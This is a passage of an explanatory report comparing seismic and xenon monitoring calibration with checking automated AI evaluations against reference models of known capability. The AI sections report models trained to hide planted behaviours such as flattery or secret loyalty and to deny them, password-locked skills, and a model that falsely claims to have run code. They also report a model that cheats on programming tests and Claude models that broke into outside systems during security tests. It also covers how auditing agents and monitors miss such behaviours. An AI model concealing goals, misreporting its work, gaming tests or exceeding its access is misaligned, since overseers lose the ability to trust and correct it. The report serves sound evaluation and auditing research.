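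A larger exercise in 2019 used plants in Belgium and Canada and four IMS stations. The plants' daily release figures gave no better overall score than annual totals spread over the year, but they improved the scores by about 10 per cent for samples in which the two plants supplied at least half of the xenon. Adding estimates for other sources, such as nuclear reactors, raised the scores by 18 per cent compared with using the two plants alone.

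The xenon from these plants mixes with xenon from elsewhere, so a poor score may be due to an unknown source or a bad model. IMS samplers also collect air for 12 to 24 hours at a time, which makes a cloud's arrival time less precise. Releasing a special tracer avoids the first problem because the air contains almost none of it beforehand, but it costs more and tests the model only in the weather on the days of the release.

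### How often to recalibrate

An agency should recalibrate before changes in the path or the instruments can cause a larger error than it can accept. A rough interval is the acceptable error divided by the rate of change. During the 12 days of blasts at Hukkakero in 2014, the travel time of stratospheric sound to IS37 varied by up to 30 seconds, or about 9 km. If the change had been steady and the agency could accept an error of 10 seconds, a correction would have stayed accurate enough for about four days.

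Nobody can fire a calibration shot every four days at every place that matters, so for sound in air and for gases, agencies calculate a new correction for each event from that day's weather data and use known events to check the calculation. These checks need to cover each season and wind direction, and agencies should repeat them when a weather centre changes its model or the IDC changes its software. *Comprehensive exploration of the IDC infrasound pipeline* (2025) reports that the IDC has changed or replaced many of its infrasound algorithms over the years.

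How often a seismic station needs recalibrating depends on its equipment and software, which change much faster than the rock. Weekly blasts at a mine are a convenient way to check them. If the difference between the P-wave arrival times at two stations suddenly shifts by a second, the likely cause is a clock, a sensor or the software. This check needs at least two stations. At Hukkakero, for example, the origin times are calculated from ARCES data, so an error in the ARCES clock would shift them by the same amount and leave the station's travel times looking normal.

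## What an AI model of known capability would be, and how to make one

The military blasts at Hukkakero can test a monitoring network because their location is known independently of the network's recordings. An AI model's capabilities have no such independent reference, because evaluators can observe them only by giving the model a task, and the result depends on how they present the task.

### Why a score is usually a lower bound

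Elicitation is the prompting, tools, training and effort that an evaluator uses to bring out what a model can do. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) tested five AI agents on 50 unpublished problems in theoretical physics, once with web search and once without. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved 49 with search and 46 without. GLM 5.3 solved fewer with search (21 rather than 26), largely because an early sign error spread through a set of linked problems. Each agent ran only once under each condition, so chance may explain differences of a few problems.

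Anthropic's Opus 5.5 solved 46 of the 50 problems with search and 46 without, but not the same 46. With search, it failed one problem that it solved without search, because it kept reaching its output length limit. It can therefore solve at least 47, more than either score shows. A failure may come from a missing tool, a short limit or bad luck, but a correct answer that the model could not have guessed or looked up shows that it can solve the problem at least some of the time.

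When a model can guess, its score may overstate what it knows. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, examined WMDP-Bio, a public multiple-choice test of biology knowledge related to weapons. Each question has four options, so blind guessing should score 25 per cent, but always choosing the longest answer scores 46. If a model knows a share *k* of the answers and guesses the rest with success rate *g*, its score is

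*s* = *k* + (1 − *k*) *g*, so *k* = (*s* − *g*) / (1 − *g*).

A score of 50 per cent then means that the model can answer 33 per cent of the questions without guessing if it picks at random on the rest, but only 7 per cent if it picks the longest option on the rest.

A useful definition of known capability therefore has three parts: a success rate, the tasks and elicitation that produced it, and evidence that doesn't come from the evaluation under test. *Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) warns that a reference measurement reveals a model's "true capability" only if it is itself valid ground truth. If the measurement is systematically wrong, any guarantee based on it holds only relative to that measurement.

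### How strong a label each kind of evidence gives

Evidence about a reference model can come from how its developers trained it, from thorough measurement by an independent team, or from agreement among ordinary test scores. AI researchers have no agreed equivalent of the GTX labels for seismic events. The last column of the table is a rough analogy, not part of any published scheme.

| Evidence | What it can establish | Main weakness | Closest location label |
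|---|---|---|---|
| Training that plants a behaviour | The behaviour is present | The planting may fail or damage the model | GT1 or GT2 |
| Training that leaves knowledge out | The model has little of that knowledge stored | Some relevant text may slip through | GT5 |
| Thorough independent measurement | The model succeeds at least this often on these tasks | Poor elicitation or a wrong answer key | GT5 |
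| Agreement among test scores | The model ranks above or below others | The tests may share a fault | GT25, or a group of events with no anchor |

A planted behaviour resembles a mine blast whose position is known from a satellite image but whose exact time is not. The developers know from the training data which behaviour they tried to plant, but they still have to measure how often it appears.

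### Planting a behaviour

Researchers call a model with a deliberately planted behaviour a model organism, after the animals that biologists breed for experiments. They plant behaviours because the ground truth about naturally occurring misbehaviour is often unknown, as *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026) explains. In 2025 researchers at Anthropic trained a model with a hidden objective of getting high scores from the software that rates answers during training. Teams that did not know the objective then investigated the model and identified the objective, according to *The Model Organism Lottery* (Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues, 2026).

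One model says little about other behaviours, so Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026), in *AuditBench*, built a collection of 56. They chose 14 behaviours, including flattery, inventing citations and a secret loyalty to one country's interests. They planted each in Llama 3.3 70B, a model whose weights (the numbers that training adjusts) are public. They used two methods:

- Demonstrations: they trained the model on 3,000 conversations that showed the behaviour and 3,000 ordinary ones.
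- Documents: they trained it on 40,000 invented reports that described the behaviour in a fictitious model, then told it that it was that model.

The models often disclosed their planted behaviour when asked about it, so Sheshadri and colleagues trained them not to, again by two methods. Combining fourteen behaviours with two ways of planting them and two ways of concealing them gave 56 models. To check that the planting had worked, the team ran each model through 50 scenarios designed to bring out its behaviour. Another AI model scored each response from 0 to 10, and a score of 5 or more counted as showing the behaviour. All 56 models showed their behaviour more strongly than the original Llama did.

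A behaviour can be stronger than in the original model and still be too weak for a reference. In *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026) screened 13 smaller AuditBench models based on Qwen3-14B before using them. They set two conditions in advance. A model had to show its behaviour on more than half of the prompts designed to trigger it. Its rate also had to exceed the original Qwen's by more than 20 percentage points, even at the lower end of the 95 per cent confidence interval.

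Only seven of the 13 models passed, and the six that failed included those trained for flattery, deference to users and secret loyalty. The behaviours may still have been present, because Kane and colleagues wrote their own prompts and chose their own thresholds. But anyone relying on the labels alone might have blamed an evaluation for missing behaviours that the models rarely showed. A label should therefore include the behaviour's measured rate, the uncertainty in that rate and the prompts used to measure it.

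How often the behaviour occurs without its trigger also matters. Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to train your model organism*, planted three biases in the medical reasoning of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, including one that favours aggressive treatment for young patients. They tested the model on pairs of cases that differed only in whether the trigger, such as the patient's youth, was present. A model that recommends aggressive treatment for everyone would score highly on the trigger cases without having the intended age bias.

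Wang and colleagues also argue that a good model organism must keep its general abilities and produce natural-looking output. They compare each model organism with the original model on general knowledge, conversation quality, and whether an AI judge can tell the two models' reasoning apart.

Planting can do serious damage by these measures. For an earlier collection called Pando, researchers trained models to follow a hidden rule when answering yes-or-no questions, such as whether to buy a car. Wang and colleagues sampled 80 of these models, which averaged 86 per cent of the original model's score for conversation but only 47 per cent of its score for natural reasoning. One model gave no explanation when asked for its reasons, because its training had taught it to reply with a single word. An evaluation might fail to discover such a model's rule only because the model can no longer explain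 itself.

Retraining on pairs of better and worse answers, instead of only on examples to copy, repaired much of the damage. Developers of reference models should therefore measure side effects as well as the planted behaviour, and keep the original model for comparison.

A control that has had similar training but lacks the behaviour is an even better comparison. Kane and colleagues made five pairs of models and controls. In one pair, the model stopped warning users about obvious dangers when its instructions indicated that nobody would review its replies, while the control gave the warnings regardless of its instructions. If an evaluation reports a hidden behaviour in both models, the result may be due to the extra training.

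### Leaving knowledge out

A negative reference is a model that lacks a particular capability. Developers can't reliably make one by training an ordinary model to refuse or forget. Removing a capability from a model that already has it is extremely hard, according to *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026). O'Brien and colleagues report that others have undone existing safeguards of this kind with at most a few hundred steps of further training.

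They therefore filtered out text about biology with possible uses in weapons, then trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on 550 billion tokens (words or parts of words). A simple program searched each document for words on a list of technical terms. The strict version of the filter discarded any document with two or more of these terms, which removed about 8 per cent of the documents in the main training stage and 9 per cent in a shorter final stage. The milder version differed only in the final stage, where a second program checked the flagged documents and restored the harmless ones, lowering the share removed to 5 per cent.

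O'Brien and colleagues trained an otherwise similar model on unfiltered data, so the set has one model trained on the relevant text and others trained on far less of it. All the models performed about equally well on unrelated subjects.

To make sure the filtered models weren't merely better or worse at guessing, O'Brien and colleagues removed every question that three other AI models could answer from the options alone, which left 868 questions. They also made a second test in which the model rates how likely each answer is without seeing the other options. The filtered models scored no better than chance on this second test.

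They then tried to restore the knowledge by training the filtered models for 10,000 steps on about 300 million tokens of relevant scientific text. The filtered models resisted this far better than models with safeguards added after training. This is strong evidence that the knowledge was not simply hidden in the filtered models, because hidden knowledge usually returns quickly.

However, the filtered models did well when they could read a passage containing the answer. The label should therefore be "does not have this knowledge stored" rather than "cannot answer these questions". An evaluation with web access could correctly give a filtered model a high score, so the label must specify which tools it covers.

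Filters also make mistakes. *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) describes one that caught 98 per cent of the target documents, but only 44 per cent of what it removed was on target. A model could still learn from the 2 per cent it missed, and losing so much other text could leave the model weak in neighbouring subjects. The paper also describes gradient routing, an alternative that directs what the model learns about a topic into a chosen set of weights, which developers can then delete. This can work even when some of the documents are mislabelled.

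### Locking a skill behind a password

A third kind of constructed model has a skill but doesn't normally show it. In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (2024), researchers collected pairs of answers to the same problems, one from a weak model and one from a strong model. They then trained a model to give the strong answer when the problem came with a password and the weak answer otherwise. The usual password was an ordinary one-sentence request to take care with a special problem. To keep other phrases from triggering strong answers, they included a wrong password in 80 per cent of the weak examples.

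Such a model is especially useful for checking elicitation. Its score with the password shows what it can do, and its score without the password is what an evaluator would see at first. If those scores are 70 and 20 per cent, an evaluator who reaches 60 per cent without knowing the password has recovered four-fifths of the difference.

The lock may be easier to overcome than a natural failure to show a skill. In a comment on Cloud and Slocum's *narrow finetuning is different* (2025), a researcher from the password study described a small follow-up experiment in which a lock added by later training was more fragile than one built in from the start. The researcher's best guess was that unlocking a more realistic model would take 2 to 10 times as many training examples as it did in the study.

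### Making a graded series

An evaluation may be accurate for very strong and very weak models but inaccurate for those in between. Checking this requires a series of models whose capabilities differ by known amounts.

One inexpensive way to make a series is to blend the weights of a model organism with those of the original model:

blended weights = (1 − *q*) × original weights + *q* × trained weights.

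Setting *q* = 0 gives the original model, and *q* = 1 gives the full model organism. Wang and colleagues tried this on a model with the age bias. The full model chose the biased answer in 72 per cent of the trigger cases. The rate had not fallen at *q* = 0.8, and it dropped below the level they had set for counting the bias as successfully planted only at 0.6 or below. Because the behaviour does not change in proportion to *q*, developers have to measure it at every step.

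Developers can also use checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved during training, or models of the same family in several sizes. Later checkpoints and larger models usually perform better, but this gives only an expected ranking. A particular skill may appear suddenly or get worse for a while, so developers need to measure these models too.

In the Pando collection, the hidden rules vary in difficulty in steps. They are decision trees one to four levels deep, so the complexity of each is known exactly. Szablewski and colleagues recommend extending their own work in a similar way, with developers planting the same behaviour at several strengths.

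An evaluator can check the grading software alone without a model of known capability. The evaluator submits answers to 1,000 tasks, 350 of them already proved correct and the rest already proved wrong, so the right score is exactly 35 per cent. This is like adding known explosion signals to real recordings, and it has the same weakness, because answers that don't resemble those of real models may be unusually easy to grade. The test also can't show whether the evaluation brings out a model's abilities.

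### Measuring a model independently

For an ordinary model, nobody knows the capabilities from the training alone. An independent team can establish a lower bound by testing it more thoroughly than the automated evaluation will:

1. Choose tasks whose answers experts or a reliable program can check, and that the model can't have seen.
2. Try several prompts, sets of tools and time limits, preferably with people who had no part in building the evaluation.
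3. Repeat each attempt, so that one lucky or unlucky run doesn't decide the result.
4. Record the best method and the date, because better elicitation may later raise the figure.

The team should choose the best method on one set of tasks and measure it on another, because the highest of several noisy scores tends to be too high.

Further training is the most powerful form of elicitation, but it can also teach a model a skill it lacked, so success only after long training leaves the model's original capability uncertain. Failure despite long training, as with O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models, is much better evidence that the skill was missing than failure under ordinary prompting.

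*TheoPhysEval* comes close to this kind of measurement. Specialists supplied the problems, most agents worked at their highest reasoning setting, and there was no limit on cost. A program could check each answer, which was a number or a sequence of numbers. But with only 50 problems and one attempt at each, the estimated success rates are imprecise. If the problems are a random sample of similar ones, 49 correct answers are compatible with a true rate of about 90 to nearly 100 per cent, and 46 with about 81 to 97 per cent.

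Researchers can also use thorough searches to label behaviours that nobody planted. Kane and colleagues used Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a model that sometimes claims to have run code when it has not. Another group had found this with a large automated search for prompts that produce unexpected behaviour. The same search found no prompt that made the model lash out at users or recommend hard drugs. The positive label is strong because anyone can run the prompts and see the false claims, but the two negative labels are weaker because a longer search might still find prompts that produce those behaviours.

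### Errors in the answer key

An evaluator who compares a model's answers with a key assumes that the key is right. Chandra and colleagues at first marked GPT-6 Astra wrong on several problems besides the one it ultimately failed. When they rechecked those problems with the experts who had written them, they found subtle errors in the human solutions, and the model's answer matched the corrected one in every case.

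They also found two questions that had more than one reasonable answer because the conventions were not fully specified, and they changed the answer key to allow for this. The one problem that no agent solved asks for the equation behind a given curve, and its intended solution involves some wordplay, so even this failure is weak evidence of a gap in the model's physics ability.

Errors like these matter most for the best models. Suppose a share *e* of the answer key is wrong, and a model's answers are right with probability *p* and never match the wrong entries. Its measured score is then *p*(1 − *e*). With 6 per cent of the key wrong, a model that is right 98 per cent of the time scores 92, while one that is right 50 per cent of the time scores 47. The stronger model loses about twice as many points, and a perfect model would score 94.

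A grader can also mark a wrong answer as correct if the answer key contains the same mistake. Such shared mistakes are possible in *TheoPhysEval* because some of its experts used AI tools to help solve their problems. The tools' answers could have influenced theirs, much as knowing when a seismic wave should arrive can influence an analyst's reading of its arrival time. Rechecking only the answers marked wrong would never reveal such an error, so evaluators should also have someone solve a random sample of the problems again without seeing the key or the model's answers.

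*Evaluation Cards* (2026), a proposed standard for reporting AI evaluations, asks evaluators to explain how they validated their ground truth. This includes how they handled ambiguous questions, how much human graders agreed, and whether refusals or badly formatted answers count as failures.

### Agreement among ordinary test scores

Many models already have scores on dozens of public tests. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), from the research organisation Epoch AI, describes a way to combine them into a single scale. The method estimates the ability of every model and the difficulty of every test together. In the simplest method of this kind, called a Rasch model, the chance that a model of ability θ succeeds on a task of difficulty *b* is

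*P* = 1 / (1 + e^(−(θ − *b*))).

A model whose ability equals the task's difficulty succeeds half the time. It succeeds 73 per cent of the time if its ability is one unit higher than the difficulty, and 88 per cent if it is two units higher.

Only differences matter in this formula, so someone has to fix the scale's position. *Frontier Lag* (2026) reports that the Epoch Capabilities Index, which uses this approach, sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. *FrontierCS 2* (2026), a test of computer science research, includes Kimi K2.7 only to mark zero on its scale. These anchor values are set by convention, like the zero of a thermometer. They don't show which tasks the models can do, so the models aren't references of known capability.

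Different collections of tests tend to rank models similarly. *Messier* (2026) fitted a Rasch model to its own collection of results, compared the ranking of 74 models with Epoch's, and found a rank correlation of 0.84, where 1 would mean identical order. This agreement supports using the scale to choose a clearly stronger and a clearly weaker model, but it doesn't show that the scores are right, because both collections could contain leaked questions or favour the same style of answer. The scale therefore has the same weakness as a group of earthquakes located together without an anchor.

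The scale can also fail for new kinds of model. *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) used earlier models with estimated abilities as references for newer ones. An AI judge compared how the models solved easy tasks, and the researchers used these comparisons to predict performance on harder tasks. For 16 models from late 2025 and early 2026, the prediction error was about a fifth of the error from assuming that each new model was as able as the average reference.

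But when the researchers applied the method to early 2025, it underestimated the first reasoning models, which, unlike any of the reference models, work through a problem at length before they answer. The study's "ground truth" was itself an ability fitted to test scores, so the study shows only that one set of scores can predict another, not that either measures capability correctly.

### Whether planted behaviours are too easy to find

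Developers usually plant a behaviour by fine-tuning, training a finished model further on a small set of examples. Cloud and Slocum argue that such narrow training differs from the broad training that produces ordinary models. If every example is about the same topic, the topic may influence everything the model does. Slocum had planted false facts in models to make test cases for auditors, and the facts came up in conversations barely related to them.

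Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, showed how strong this effect can be. They studied 33 model organisms based on seven models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. They ran each one on unrelated web text and compared its activations, the numbers it computes internally, with those of the original model. The differences on the first five tokens were often enough to reveal the subject of the fine-tuning.

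*Believe It or Not* (2025) found that models often revealed an implanted fact when asked whether they had any surprising beliefs. The documents used to implant the facts contained words like "surprising" far more often than ordinary web pages do. An evaluation that exposes a fact this way is detecting the method of implanting it, and might miss the same belief in a model that acquired it naturally.

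One remedy is to mix unrelated text into the fine-tuning data. Minder and colleagues found that this removed most of the trace, though it sometimes also made the behaviour harder to plant. In a stricter test, Szablewski and colleagues planted three harmless behaviours by seven methods and adjusted the training so that almost all versions of a behaviour appeared about equally often, within 6 percentage points. With one detection tool, mixing made the behaviour much harder to find in two of eight comparisons, much easier in two, and made little difference in four. Some of the earlier benefit may therefore have come from weakening the behaviour rather than hiding it better.

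Two other methods worked better. Szablewski and colleagues rebuilt a late stage of one model's original training with the behaviour included in its data, and the results were usually among the hardest to detect. They also trained fresh models on the outputs of models that already had the behaviour. This second method needed far fewer resources and reduced the same tool's average success from 41 to 16 per cent.

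*Pre-training interventions, ex post facto* (2026) describes another method, which starts planting the behaviour before the model is trained as an assistant. This had fewer side effects than planting it at the end of training, which had made models more willing to believe in invented organisations. The new method reduced that willingness by 30 to 46 percentage points.

However, a planted behaviour isn't always easier to find. Wang and colleagues re-examined 19 of Szablewski's models and found that one simple tool worked better on those that had kept more of their general ability. Among their own medical models, those with the race bias revealed more about it if they had kept more medical knowledge, but those with the gender bias revealed less if they had kept more of their conversational quality. Subtracting a fixed amount from an evaluation's score therefore can't correct for the artificial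 planting.

Cloud and Slocum also give three reasons not to dismiss these models. Companies let customers fine-tune models on narrow data, so some models in real use have the same peculiarities. A future model with a dangerous goal might think about that goal constantly, which would leave a similar trace. When researchers understand why an effect occurs, they can sometimes predict that it will occur in ordinary training too.

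A sensible set of reference models includes several versions of each behaviour, planted by different methods and matched in strength, and some behaviours that arose naturally. If an evaluation detects only the versions planted by one method, it is probably detecting the method rather than the behaviour.

### Dangerous references and harmless substitutes

The most direct check on an evaluation of dangerous capabilities would use a model known to have them. Making one could create the danger that the evaluation is meant to prevent, because someone might steal or misuse the model. Publishing its weights would be worse, since nobody can recall the copies.

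A harmless substitute would work for many purposes. Szablewski and colleagues planted false facts about baking cakes, a preference for Italian food and a habit of mentioning submarines in military discussions. A developer could also train a model to do ordinary mathematics only when given a password, or remove all text about some harmless specialist subject from the training data. Developers can use these models to test whether an evaluation detects hidden behaviour, brings out a hidden skill or wrongly indicates that a model has knowledge it lacks.

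Substitutes have limits, as chemical explosions do when they stand in for nuclear tests. A locked mathematics skill tests much of the same evaluation software as a dangerous biology skill would, but it doesn't test the biology questions, the experts' grading or the model's tendency to refuse dangerous requests. Szablewski and colleagues also warn that their models, with about a billion parameters, are probably too small for complex behaviour such as deception.

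The WMDP-Bio questions are a closer substitute. Biologists wrote them to test knowledge that is related to weapons but harmless in itself. A high score doesn't show that a model could help someone build a weapon, because that would also take practical skills the test doesn't cover.

Negative references avoid most of the hazard because they contain less of the dangerous knowledge than an ordinary model does. O'Brien and colleagues publicly released theirs along with the unfiltered model they had trained on ordinary data. The unfiltered model is weaker than many models already available.

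Planted biases need more care, even when they seem minor. Wang and colleagues consulted clinicians, used no patient records, and say that none of their biased medical models will be used clinically. But they published the models, so every copy needs a clear label.

If an evaluator needs a dangerous positive reference, a developer can use a powerful model it already keeps under restricted access instead of training a new one. The evaluator's software would run inside the developer's secure system and send out only the scores. The model's label would be based on measurement, so it would give a lower bound on the capability, not an exact value.

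## Using reference models to check an automated AI evaluation

An evaluator can run an automated evaluation on reference models and compare the evaluation's reports with the models' known capabilities and behaviours. This comparison gives the evaluation's detection rate, false-alarm rate and typical error size. Researchers have done parts of this check since 2025, mostly on models with planted behaviours.

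### A procedure

The check works best with two teams. An evaluation team runs the software, and a reference team keeps the reference models and their labels.

1. The evaluation team freezes the software, prompts, tasks and time limits, along with the version of every AI model that acts as a tester or grader. It also writes down what will count as a detection.
2. The reference team assembles models that have the capability or behaviour, controls that lack it, and ordinary models due for evaluation. It gives them all neutral names and doesn't reveal how many are references.
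3. The evaluation team runs the complete process on every model, as it would for a real assessment.
4. The reference team opens the labels and counts the detections among the positive references and the false alarms among the controls.
5. If the evaluation reports success rates, the teams compare them with the known rates and count how many of the stated intervals contain the known rate.
6. The evaluation team traces the errors to their causes and corrects them.
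7. Both teams repeat the check with reference models that nobody has used before.

A neutral name does not conceal a reference model if something else identifies it. Sheshadri and colleagues explain, for example, that each AuditBench model is told it is "PRISM-4 from Nexus Research". An AI agent trained on text about AuditBench could recognise the phrase and use it to guide its search, much as an analyst who knows the test site may mark a signal's arrival at the expected time. The reference team should therefore give every model, including the ordinary ones, the same kind of instructions.

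### How many reference models the check needs

Suppose the evaluation finds a planted capability in 27 of 30 positive references. The detection rate is 90 per cent, but the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about 74 to 97 per cent, so the evaluation might miss as many as a quarter of such models.

Showing that misses are rare takes more models. If the true miss rate were 5 per cent, the chance of finding all of *n* independent references would be 0.95ⁿ, which first falls below 5 per cent at *n* = 59. An evaluator who wants to show with 95 per cent confidence that the miss rate is under 5 per cent therefore needs 59 models and no misses. With one miss, the evaluator needs 93 models.

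The controls need similar numbers. One false alarm among 30 controls gives a rate of 3.3 per cent, with an interval from about 0.6 to 17 per cent. This range matters a lot when the behaviour is rare. If 50 of 1,000 ordinary models have the behaviour and the evaluation finds 45 of them, a false-alarm rate of 3.3 per cent means it also flags about 31 of the other 950, so 59 per cent of its alarms are correct. At 17 per cent, it flags about 162 of the 950, and only 22 per cent of its alarms are correct.

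These calculations treat every reference model as an independent case, but the models are rarely independent. Sheshadri and colleagues ran their auditing agent 16 times on each of 56 models, or 896 times for each set of tools. If all 896 runs were independent, a success rate of 35.5 per cent would have a margin of about ±3 points. But the models share only 14 behaviours, and if every run on a given behaviour had the same result, the margin would be about ±25 points. The real margin lies somewhere between, because runs on the same behaviour are partly alike, as are recordings of aftershocks whose waves follow nearly the same path.

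### Checking estimates and margins

Many evaluations report a success rate instead of a yes or no. Suppose a reference model scores 62 per cent, plus or minus 3, on an evaluation, but scored 70 per cent, plus or minus 4, in a thorough independent measurement. The uncertainty of the difference is √(3² + 4²) = 5 points, so the 8-point gap is larger than chance would normally produce.

A measured reference gives only a lower bound on the model's ability, so a score well below it means the evaluation's elicitation or grading is at fault. A score well above it may mean that the evaluation brought out more of the model's ability or that the grader accepted wrong answers, and someone has to read the answers to find out which.

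With 20 reference models, about 19 of the 95 per cent intervals should contain the known rate for their model. If only 14 do, the stated margins are almost certainly too narrow, because accurate margins would give 14 or fewer only about 1 time in 3,000.

The errors on reference models also give a more accurate margin of error. Suppose an evaluation with 1,000 tasks has a stated margin of ±3 points, but its errors on the reference models correspond to a margin of ±8. The limited number of tasks explains only the ±3, which leaves √(8² − 3²) = 7.4 points unexplained. Running 10,000 tasks would cut the ±3 to about ±1, but the total margin would fall only to about ±7.5. The evaluator should publish the wider margin until someone finds the cause of the unexplained error.

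Adding 8 points to every score would be risky because the fault may not affect a new model as much as it affected the reference models. Fixing the cause, such as a grader that rejects correct answers in an unusual format, is safer.

### An auditing agent tested on planted behaviours

Sheshadri and colleagues used their AuditBench models to test an automated auditor, an AI agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5. The agent questioned a model until it had written 25,000 tokens, then listed ten guesses about the model's hidden behaviour. Another AI model checked whether any of the ten was right.

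The agent succeeded in 35.5 per cent of runs with ordinary conversation alone. Sheshadri and colleagues then gave it one extra tool at a time. The best tool raised the success rate to 58.0 per cent. It used a helper model to write many different openings, which the audited model continued as plain text instead of answering as an assistant.

Most of the improvement came from models that had learned their behaviour from documents. The agent succeeded on these 83 to 87 per cent of the time with the best tool. The hardest models had learned from demonstrations and had received the more effective of two kinds of training against confessing. The agent succeeded on these only 22.2 per cent of the time across all the tools, and no tool beat ordinary conversation by more than 2.1 percentage points. A test that used only document-trained models would have made the best tool look far more reliable than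 it is. The overall success rate depends on the mix of reference models, just as an event detector's success rate depends on the mix of event magnitudes.

An average can also hide losses on particular behaviours. One of the tools was a set of transcripts from Petri, an automated auditor from Anthropic that turns short instructions into test conversations. With the transcripts, the agent's overall success rate fell to 30.9 per cent. It found deference to users in 41 of 64 runs, up from 17, but a behaviour concerning animal welfare in only 37, down from 60. Agents that read the summaries relied on them too heavily and asked the model about a third as many questions. An evaluator who changes a tool should report which reference models the evaluation now misses, just as the Oslo experts came to recommend reporting which event locations get worse.

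The study also shows why the check has to cover the whole process. Several tools produced good evidence when the researchers tested them separately, but did little to help the agent. In two-thirds of the runs where the agent had a simpler text-completion tool, it never used the tool. Another tool, applied to a model that cheats on programming tests, pointed to the format of programming problems, but the agent asked generic coding questions and missed the cheating.

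Allowing ten guesses makes lucky matches more likely, as a wide matching window does for seismic events. An agent that picked ten behaviours at random from a list of 40 containing the right one would succeed a quarter of the time. The real agent had no such list, so this calculation doesn't give its rate of lucky matches, but an evaluator can measure that rate by running the same agent on the original Llama model and counting how often its guesses match one of the 14 planted behaviours. The scores also include no false-alarm rate, because all 56 models had a planted behaviour and wrong guesses carried no penalty.

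Sheshadri and colleagues recount that in 2025 four teams of people investigated an Anthropic model with a hidden objective, and three of them found the objective. People can't repeat such a test once they know the answer. Researchers later gave the same model to AI agents, which can start afresh each time.

### Bloom and its ten quirky models

Petri explores a model broadly, while another Anthropic tool, Bloom (Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues, 2025), measures how often a model shows one chosen behaviour. An AI agent writes scenarios that might bring out the behaviour, then plays the user and simulates any software the model uses. An AI judge scores each conversation from 1 to 10, and those scoring 7 or more count as showing the behaviour.

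To check the tool, Gupta and colleagues made ten reference models by giving Claude models written instructions to behave oddly, which takes far fewer resources than training. They hid these instructions from the tester and the judge. They ran 50 conversations with each reference model and 50 with the same model without the instructions. For nine of the ten behaviours, the reference model scored clearly higher.

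The exception was self-promotion. When Gupta and colleagues read the transcripts, they found that the ordinary model promoted itself about as often as the one instructed to. The ordinary model had been mislabelled as a control, so Bloom did not miss a real difference. Evaluators should check the controls before the test, because if they discard a bad pair afterwards, they can easily excuse real failures the same way. Even with this pair excluded, nine successes out of nine are compatible with a true detection rate of about 70 per cent.

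The test shows that Bloom can tell a model with a strong quirk from one without it, but not that a reported rate of 30 per cent is accurate, because nobody had an independent figure for how often the models would behave this way.

Gupta and colleagues tested the judge separately by scoring 40 conversations by hand and comparing their scores with those of 11 AI models. Claude Opus 4.1 came closest, with a rank correlation of 0.86, followed by Claude Sonnet 4.5 with 0.75. Opus agreed with people best on conversations that showed the behaviour strongly or hardly at all. Opus 4.1 and Sonnet 4.5 had an advantage because the researchers had refined the judge's instructions after studying those models' mistakes.

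The choice of tester also affects the result. One quirky model grew steadily more enthusiastic during a conversation. It scored about 6 points above its control with the other testers, but only about 1 point above it with GPT-5. A successful check therefore applies only to the combination of tester and judge used, and the evaluator has to repeat it after replacing either.

### Past incidents as known cases

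Real incidents can serve as references for software that searches records of AI behaviour. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes how the company searched that summer for cases in which its Claude models had broken into outside systems during security tests. An AI agent selected about 141,000 transcripts in which Claude might have had internet access, and a scan of these revealed three incidents.

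The selection had missed a set of transcripts. Anthropic's staff noticed them in August while preparing records for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, and found a fourth incident among them. They then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. A simple scan for signs of internet access flagged 9.2 million of these, and Claude reviewed those. The review found all four known incidents again and no others as serious.

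The fourth incident was missing from the original results because its transcripts never reached the scan. An evaluator who tests only the last stage, by giving it transcripts of known incidents, would miss this kind of fault. To catch it, known cases have to enter at the beginning, among the unsorted records.

Finding four out of four is encouraging but weak evidence. If the wider scan could find only half of such incidents, it would still find all four about 6 per cent of the time. An earlier automated search had also found three of the four, so they may be easier than average for software to find.

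### Comparisons that only rank models

Running the same evaluation on many models shows which ones score higher, but a fault that affects them all can leave the ranking unchanged. Gupta and colleagues used Bloom to compare 16 leading models on four behaviours. On one of these, a model's bias towards itself, Bloom ranked four Claude models in the same order as an earlier Anthropic evaluation. The measured rates of bias differed, so the agreement supports only the ranking.

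The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) had studied more than 30 leading systems by the time it published its *Frontier AI Trends Report*. A long series from one laboratory is useful for tracking progress, but evaluators can't use the older models in it to detect a constant error unless they know those models' capabilities from other evidence.

Linking test scores statistically, as Epoch AI does, has the same limit. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) placed 26 AI systems on one scale using their results on 228 software tasks. The scale builds on METR's time horizon, which is how long a person needs to do the tasks that a system completes half the time. Fithian improved the fit between human time and task difficulty, and the new estimates better predicted results on data not used in the fitting.

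The human times are uncertain too. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed them and found that the estimated pace of progress changed by less than 10 per cent. But a consistent error as large as the differences between individual people would shift a system's horizon by a factor of 2.3. An evaluator who labels a reference model with a horizon of 10 hours should therefore allow for a range of about 4 to 23 hours.

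The published tests differ in what the researchers knew beforehand.

| Test | Known beforehand | What it can check |
|---|---|---|
| AuditBench (Sheshadri and colleagues) | 14 planted behaviours | Detection by the whole auditing agent |
| Bloom's quirky models (Gupta and colleagues) | Ten behaviours written into instructions | Detection, with controls for comparison |
| Bloom's judge (Gupta and colleagues) | Human scores for 40 conversations | The grader alone |
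| Transcript search (Anthropic) | Four past incidents | Whether the search finds them again |
| Bloom on 16 leading models (Gupta and colleagues) | Nothing | Ranking only |
| Time-horizon scale (Fithian) | Human completion times for the tasks | Ranking and pace of progress |

Joint testing by several institutes could check their evaluation methods rather than only produce a ranking. If two institutes evaluated the same reference models without seeing the labels, differences between their scores would reveal differences between their methods, and comparing the scores with the labels would show which were more accurate. In May 2026 AISI and its Australian counterpart agreed to collaborate on best practice in evaluation and share their findings, and such a trial would fit naturally into that work.

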